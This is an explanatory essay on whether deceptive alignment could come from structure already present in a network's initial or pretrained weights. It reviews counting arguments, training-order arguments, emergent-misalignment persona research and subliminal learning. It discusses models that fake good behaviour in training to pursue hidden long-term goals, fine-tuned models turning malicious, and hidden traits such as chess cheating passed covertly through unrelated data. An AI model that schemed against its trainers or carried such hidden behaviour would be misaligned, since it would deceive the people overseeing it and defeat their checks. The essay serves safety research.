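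Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs, because far more programs implement a simple function than a complex one. If every string of L bits is treated as a program, and the computer ignores anything after the program's end, then a program that needs only ℓ bits can be followed by any of 2^(L−ℓ) endings, so its share of all strings is 2^(−ℓ). Weighting all strings equally therefore gives simpler programs more weight, which predicts that a learner will generalize. Belrose and Pope's side answered that nothing guarantees that reasoning about such programs carries over to neural networks. Hubinger said he would be happy to count settings of a network's weights instead, but that no one understood them well enough.

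This reply defends counting arguments in general, but not the assumption that all finished candidates are equally likely, which Kokotajlo's version needs. It also doesn't help settle the comparison between honest and deceptive programs. Steven Byrnes tries to settle it in a comment below Belrose and Pope's essay. He argues that a program can be very short if its goal is whatever bits happen to be in its goal slot, and that nearly all the goals it could end up with are wrong. If the model is capable enough, scheming is the best way to achieve almost any of them, so they all produce perfect training scores. Byrnes grants that most programs can't scheme at all, but thinks that anyone worried about very powerful AI has already assumed that the AI can.

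Another commenter on the essay was not convinced and cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand edge. The agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to fix this. Countless strange goals would also have fitted the new episodes, but the agent learned the intended one. Byrnes answered that an agent of that kind can't scheme, so most wrong goals would have lowered its score. The experiment is good evidence against equal odds for simple agents, but weak evidence about models that understand their own training.

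Carlsmith compares the problem to guessing where someone ate in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Chinese is a sensible guess if you know nothing about the person's tastes, and learning that they chose golf over a much larger number of cinemas shouldn't change it much. But evidence about their taste in food would quickly outweigh the count. He asks what property networks that generalize share and schemers lack. A schemer also does well on ordinary test data, so the failed prediction that networks would overfit doesn't rule schemers out. If the property is simplicity, the question is again whether schemers are simple. Carlsmith suspects that the extra thinking scheming requires matters more than the simplicity of a schemer's goals.

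*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* takes the middle position that counts provide some evidence, but weaker evidence the less they reflect how training works. In the comments on the post, one reader argued that friendly goals would be a tiny fraction of the possibilities under almost any reasonable measure. The author replied that hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. Counting the possible results won't show whether training can favour honesty as reliably as evolution favours legs, because that depends on the training process.

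### The order in which a model learns

If path dependence is high, the outcome depends on the training process. In Hubinger's second scenario, a model starts with rough proxies for what its trainers want, such as going right when they want it to get the coin. Its understanding of the world improves faster than its proxies do, until it knows more about its trainers' aims than its own goals reflect. Gradient descent can close this gap by perfecting the proxies or by building a pointer to the trainers' aims, but both take many steps. It can also extend the proxies into long-term goals. The model then works out that behaving well now will help it achieve those goals later, and it immediately uses everything it knows about its trainers. Hubinger expects gradient descent to take this third route because it is short and raises the score quickly.

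David Wheaton reached the opposite conclusion in 2023, putting the probability of deceptive alignment in the first transformative AI systems below 1%. His argument also depends on the order of events, in this case the order in which a model acquires the properties that deceptive alignment requires. If a model understands the trainers' aim before it has strong goals of its own, gradient descent can direct it toward that aim. Its understanding may be flawed, but if it believes that understanding is correct, it has no reason to deceive its trainers, and further training will correct the flaws. Deception is a danger if the model develops long-term goals first.

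Wheaton thinks that order is unlikely because gradient descent takes small steps. Making a goal slightly longer-term doesn't make deception useful, since the goal has to extend past the end of training before good behaviour during training helps achieve it. Until then, the longer-term goal only distracts the model from its current task. Awareness of training also doesn't make deception useful unless the model already has long-term goals. This is a serious objection to Hubinger's third route, which treats extending a goal as a single easy change.

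The argument is weaker if either long-term goals or a model's knowledge of its own situation is useful for another reason. Hubinger expects a model that acts in the world to need some of that knowledge. Wheaton expects developers to train for long-term goals eventually, but only after the model has learned what they want. Neither has measured the order in which a model develops these traits in a real training run.

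Both arguments assume that training builds the model over time. If the random weights already contained a complete deceptive planner, its goals and knowledge would be present together, and the order in which they develop would be irrelevant. Evidence against ready-made tickets would therefore not affect Hubinger's second scenario or Wheaton's reply to it.

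## Selection when training starts from a pretrained model

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example conversations and by reinforcement learning. The weights are random only before pretraining. When post-training begins, the network already produces fluent text and contains induction heads and many other circuits formed during pretraining.

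Researchers have also looked for lottery tickets in pretrained models. *Learning to Win Lottery Tickets in BERT Transfer via Task-agnostic Mask Training* (2022) reports that Chen and colleagues pruned BERT using its pretraining task and found subnetworks that could then learn many other language tasks. These tickets start from pretrained weights, so they don't show what a randomly initialized network contains.

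### The base case for a pretrained model

Demski objected that a network might already contain deception when training starts. In a pretrained model, something may already produce deceptive behaviour, or come close enough for post-training to strengthen it. Researchers can look for it in a pretrained model, unlike in a random network. They can ask the model to play a liar and record its activations, the numbers its units produce as it reads and writes. They can then add or remove a pattern in those activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

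It is also harder to assume that a pretrained model starts with nothing related to deception, because pretraining text includes many villains, con artists and stories about scheming machines. A model that predicts such text well has to represent these characters somehow. That doesn't mean it shares their aims, but post-training could select those representations.

### Personas and narrow fine-tuning

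The best evidence that post-training does select comes from emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on about 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, as Nadaf recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

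Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared GPT-4o's activations before and after this kind of fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features, each a direction in activation space. Of the 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and tested the effect of adding each one to the original model. Ten strongly controlled misalignment. Adding the strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

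Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a score for each answer. A score carries far less information than a written example, so it seems unlikely to specify a whole malicious character. They suggest that training is "perhaps tapping into a representation already present in the model". Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples reversed the misalignment, which also fits better with the earlier training having strengthened an existing representation than with it having built a new one.

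Nadaf located the relevant structure before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave a model with 14 billion weights the same response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected the model's representation of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four unrelated domains. The resulting directions overlapped by 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions.

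When Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised the share to as much as 45.4%.

The removal result is weaker than it looks, because the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data, and a model that learns nothing from bad examples won't become misaligned from them. The addition result doesn't have this problem. Nadaf also measured the first step of fine-tuning and found that insecure code pushed the model toward misaligned answers slightly more than the same code with an educational framing. But ordinary harmless chat pushed it further than either, so this measurement doesn't show that bad data specifically selects a bad persona. Nadaf also started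 from an instruction-tuned model, so the persona structure may come partly from that earlier training.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of such features. In four openly available models, harmful fine-tuning amplified features for manipulation, sarcasm and requests to "jailbreak" a model (get around its restrictions). Adding a single feature to one model made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Because the pretraining data was undisclosed, the team instead searched a million web documents for the text that most strongly activated these features. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

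Two of their results complicate this account. The features that fine-tuning amplified most were not the ones with the most control over behaviour. Exposure to villains in text is also evidently not enough to make the assistant act like one, since fine-tuning on the villain stories did not reliably cause misalignment, although fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did.

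*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers another possibility, that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep its personas distinct. It proposes testing this by fine-tuning a model on harmful data while forcing it to answer questionnaires in each persona as it did before fine-tuning. If the assistant still turned malicious, the shift between personas would not depend on this damage.

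### The persona selection model

Anthropic's *Persona selection model* gives a broader account of post-training along these lines, in which a pretrained model can already simulate what a helpful assistant would say, and post-training adjusts that character by promoting some responses and suppressing others. *The Persona Selection Model*, a longer post on the same idea, compares the language model to an actor or author with a vast repertoire of characters, including the assistant.

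This closely resembles the selection reading, with personas in place of subnetworks. The comparison is an inference from the form of the two accounts, since the evidence for personas comes from behaviour and activations, not from pruning. A persona is also not a ticket in Frankle and Carbin's sense, because the intact model can already produce the persona's behaviour without anyone finding a mask and training the masked subnetwork in isolation.

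*Are We Aligning the Model or Just Its Mask* points out that the account leaves open how much of a model's behaviour the persona explains. *The Persona Selection Model* also asks whether models will stay persona-like as developers use more reinforcement learning, and what would make other kinds of agency more likely. If reinforcement learning created a new deceptive planner, the account would not cover it at all.

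### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A second line of research concerns the starting weights more directly. Cloud and colleagues (2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. In the main experiment, they told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to owls, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on the remaining numbers. The student then tended to name the owl as its favourite animal.

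In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a preference for cats. The base model chose cats in 3.1% of answers. A student trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers chose them in 2.9%, and a student trained on numbers from the teacher with the cat preference chose them in 91.1%.

The trait did not pass between GPT-4.1 and Qwen, which have different base models. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found the same with letter counting. A Qwen student got better at counting letters after training on a Qwen teacher's answers to unrelated questions, when that teacher had been trained to count letters. A student based on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, about the same as the 9.3% of a student whose teacher had no special training. Nemotron could learn the skill, since training it directly on letter counting raised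 its accuracy to 80.9%.

Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small image network that starts from random weights, which makes it more relevant to Demski's argument. The network has ten outputs for the ten digits and a few extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns to classify MNIST digits using only the digit outputs. The student then learns to match the teacher's extra outputs, seeing only images of random noise. In Li and colleagues' version, a student with the teacher's starting weights classified 75.2% of real digits correctly, although it had never seen a digit or a label. A student with different starting weights scored 9.5%, about chance.

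### Why the student follows the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains this for a single small training step. A network with one output is enough to show the idea. Suppose the teacher's training changes its weights from θ₀ to θ₀ + d. Let g be the gradient of the output on some input x, measured at θ₀. The teacher's output on x then differs from the student's by about g · d. When the student takes one step of gradient descent to match the teacher's output, with learning rate λ, its weights change by

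s = λ(g · d)g.

The dot product of the two changes is

s · d = λ(g · d)²,

which is never negative. The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's, whatever the input. If the teacher made its own change in one small step to reduce some error, the student's step also reduces that error, or at worst leaves it the same to first order.

For example, let d = (0.2, 0.1), g = (1, −1) and λ = 0.5. Then g · d = 0.1 and the student moves by (0.05, −0.05). Its second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the dot product of the student's step with d is 0.005, so the step still points slightly toward the teacher.

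If the student starts from other weights, most of the difference between the two outputs comes from the different starting points, not from d. The student's gradient is also different, so the dot product can just as easily be negative as positive.

The theorem does not guarantee that the alignment lasts over the many steps of real training. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, measured it in 100 runs of the digit experiment. It was positive on 78% of steps but tiny, with an average cosine of 0.0075. When they removed the part of each step that would have helped with digits, the student still matched the teacher's extra outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell from 55% to 10%. A weak alignment that was positive on most steps was therefore enough to account for the transfer.

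### The lottery ticket explanation

The forum post *Subliminal Learning, the Lottery-Ticket Hypothesis, and Mode Connectivity* proposes that a teacher and student use the same sparse set of weights, a winning ticket, because they share an initialization. In this account, the teacher's trait is stored in those weights, and training the student to imitate the teacher changes the same weights in the student. The post uses linear mode connectivity to explain why the student can keep moving toward the teacher over many steps. Models that share their early training can often be connected by a straight line through weight space along which error stays low.

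The proposal is a reasonable guess, but the theorem explains why the starting point matters without relying on a ticket. Its derivation uses all the weights and holds just as well if the trait is spread evenly across them. Mode connectivity is also weaker support for the proposal than it might seem, because the larger networks that Frankle and colleagues tested were not connected in this way when they shared only their random starting weights. Connectivity is more plausible between copies of a pretrained language model, which share all of pretraining.

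The post suggests randomizing all the student's weights, randomizing only some layers, or copying the teacher's ticket into an otherwise newly initialized network, but it reports no results from these experiments. The small image network already provides a version of the first, and transfer vanishes there, but both explanations predict that. Copying the ticket would be a better test. If a small set of shared starting weights restored most of the transfer, and a random set of the same size did not, that would support the ticket explanation.

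Results from language models make a simple ticket explanation less likely. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that subliminal learning in open models depends on the rank of LoRA, which limits how many independent directions the added weights can use. A preference for cats transferred best from teacher to student at rank 8, and one for eagles at rank 64. With full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, the effect disappeared. If the student only needed access to the right ticket, full fine-tuning should have provided it. LoRA also doesn't pick out a sparse set of weights, because its updates are usually spread across whole weight matrices.

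The effect also depended on the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). At rank 32, a student of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used during fine-tuning, but in only 12.9% with an empty one. Nief and colleagues could not check the stronger effects that Cloud and colleagues had found in OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

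These findings also show that shared starting weights are not sufficient for a noticeable effect, since teacher and student share them under full fine-tuning too. The theorem proves only that one small step won't move the student away from the teacher. The student may still not move far enough to change its favourite animal.

### What a shared starting point contains

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, give the best evidence that subliminal learning selects something the model already has. They found that an instruction to love an animal acts mostly like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's activations, and that the student learns a similar direction. A trait passed to the student only if adding the direction to the original model also produced that trait. In one Qwen model, adding the direction did not produce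 a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students did not learn to prefer any of them. A preference therefore seems to need a usable representation in the original model before a student can learn it this way.

Dubiński and colleagues then showed that subliminal learning can also transfer something the base model lacked. They generated a random network with 420 weights and trained a teacher to predict its outputs from 50,000 examples. The network's function was arbitrary, so the base model could not have learned it in pretraining. The student trained only on the teacher's lists of words and answers to unrelated questions, with all digits removed, and still learned part of the function. The table shows this result alongside three others.

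| What the teacher learned | Comparison | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| The random function (share of variation explained) | 0.27 for the best straight-line fit | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Counting letters (accuracy) | 27.3% for the base model | 95.2% | 59.8% |
| Answering in French after a female name | 0% after a male name | 95.5% | 23.5% |
| Cheating at chess (share of games with an attempt) | 10.9% for the base model | nearly all | 58.3% |

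The result for the random function required the student to match the probabilities the teacher gave its 32 most likely next tokens. A student trained only on the teacher's words learned the format of the answers but nothing about the function. The effect is fragile, but one clear case is enough to show that a trait can depend on a shared starting point without being present in it.

The digit experiment leads to the same conclusion for random weights. Before training, the network classified 8.4% of digits correctly, so it had no working digit classifier for the student to activate. The theorem also holds whatever the teacher has learned. For example, if the teacher had learned to classify every 3 as a 7, the same starting weights would have made the student inclined to do so too. The shared initialization matters because the same change to the weights has the same effect in both networks.

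The French result is an example of the hidden behaviour that worried Demski. The student was trained only on numbers, and tests on numbers would not have revealed its response to female names. But the response came from a teacher that developers had trained to have it, not from a ticket that was already in the student by chance.

### What reinforcement learning changes

The closest finding to a lottery ticket in post-training comes from reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights changed by no more than 0.00001. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

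The researchers then retrained the model from its weights before reinforcement learning, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new model was almost identical to the first, with no weight differing by more than 0.0001, and it scored slightly higher on a set of mathematics problems (72.2% compared with 69.8%). When runs used different random seeds, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance.

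Mukherjee and colleagues compare their result to lottery tickets and think it goes further, because retraining recovers the weights as well as the performance. But Frankle and Carbin deleted the rest of the network, while Mukherjee and colleagues kept the other weights in place and in use. Their experiment shows that reinforcement learning can improve a working model by changing a small share of its weights, but it doesn't isolate a part of the model that can do the task alone.

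A small share of changed weights also does not mean that training only selected abilities the model already had. In a model with 7 billion weights, 5% is 350 million, and the random function in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment needed only 420. The changed weights were also spread across nearly every layer, and the updates used almost all the available independent directions. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text close to what the model would have written anyway, which needs only small corrections.

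To show that reinforcement learning added an ability, researchers would have to show that the base model lacked it, not just that it rarely used it. A low score on the first attempt isn't enough, because a model may succeed with a better prompt or after many tries. Dubiński and colleagues made part of this check for supervised fine-tuning. Even with 128 worked examples in its prompt, the base model predicted the random function slightly worse than it would have by always giving the average answer. After fine-tuning, the teacher predicted it well. Post-training can therefore build a new ability as well as amplify old ones, at least for a simple function and with 50,000 examples.

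### Where the selected structure came from

The base case looks less safe for pretrained models than for randomly initialized ones. Pretrained models contain features for manipulation and malice that a modest amount of fine-tuning can bring out. This falls well short of deceptive alignment, since a model that openly recommends crimes is not hiding anything from its trainers. But characters who conceal their aims are common in fiction, and these experiments give no evidence that pretrained models fail to learn such personas.

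None of this makes it more likely that the random network contained such a persona, because post-training can select something that pretraining built. A network that could not complete a sentence at initialization might gradually learn to represent villains from a great many stories, and fine-tuning could then select the villain as easily as if it had been there from the start. If the persona comes from the pretraining text, developers can change that text or inspect the model before post-training begins. Neither would help against a planner already present in the random initial weights.

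Evidence about initialization would have to come from pretraining. Researchers could pretrain several models on the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting weights, and then give them identical post-training. If the same personas formed and post-training selected the same one each time, the starting weights would have made little difference. If the selected persona changed with the starting weights, initialization would matter, but researchers would still have to find out whether it had supplied a persona or only influenced which of the personas built by pretraining was selected.
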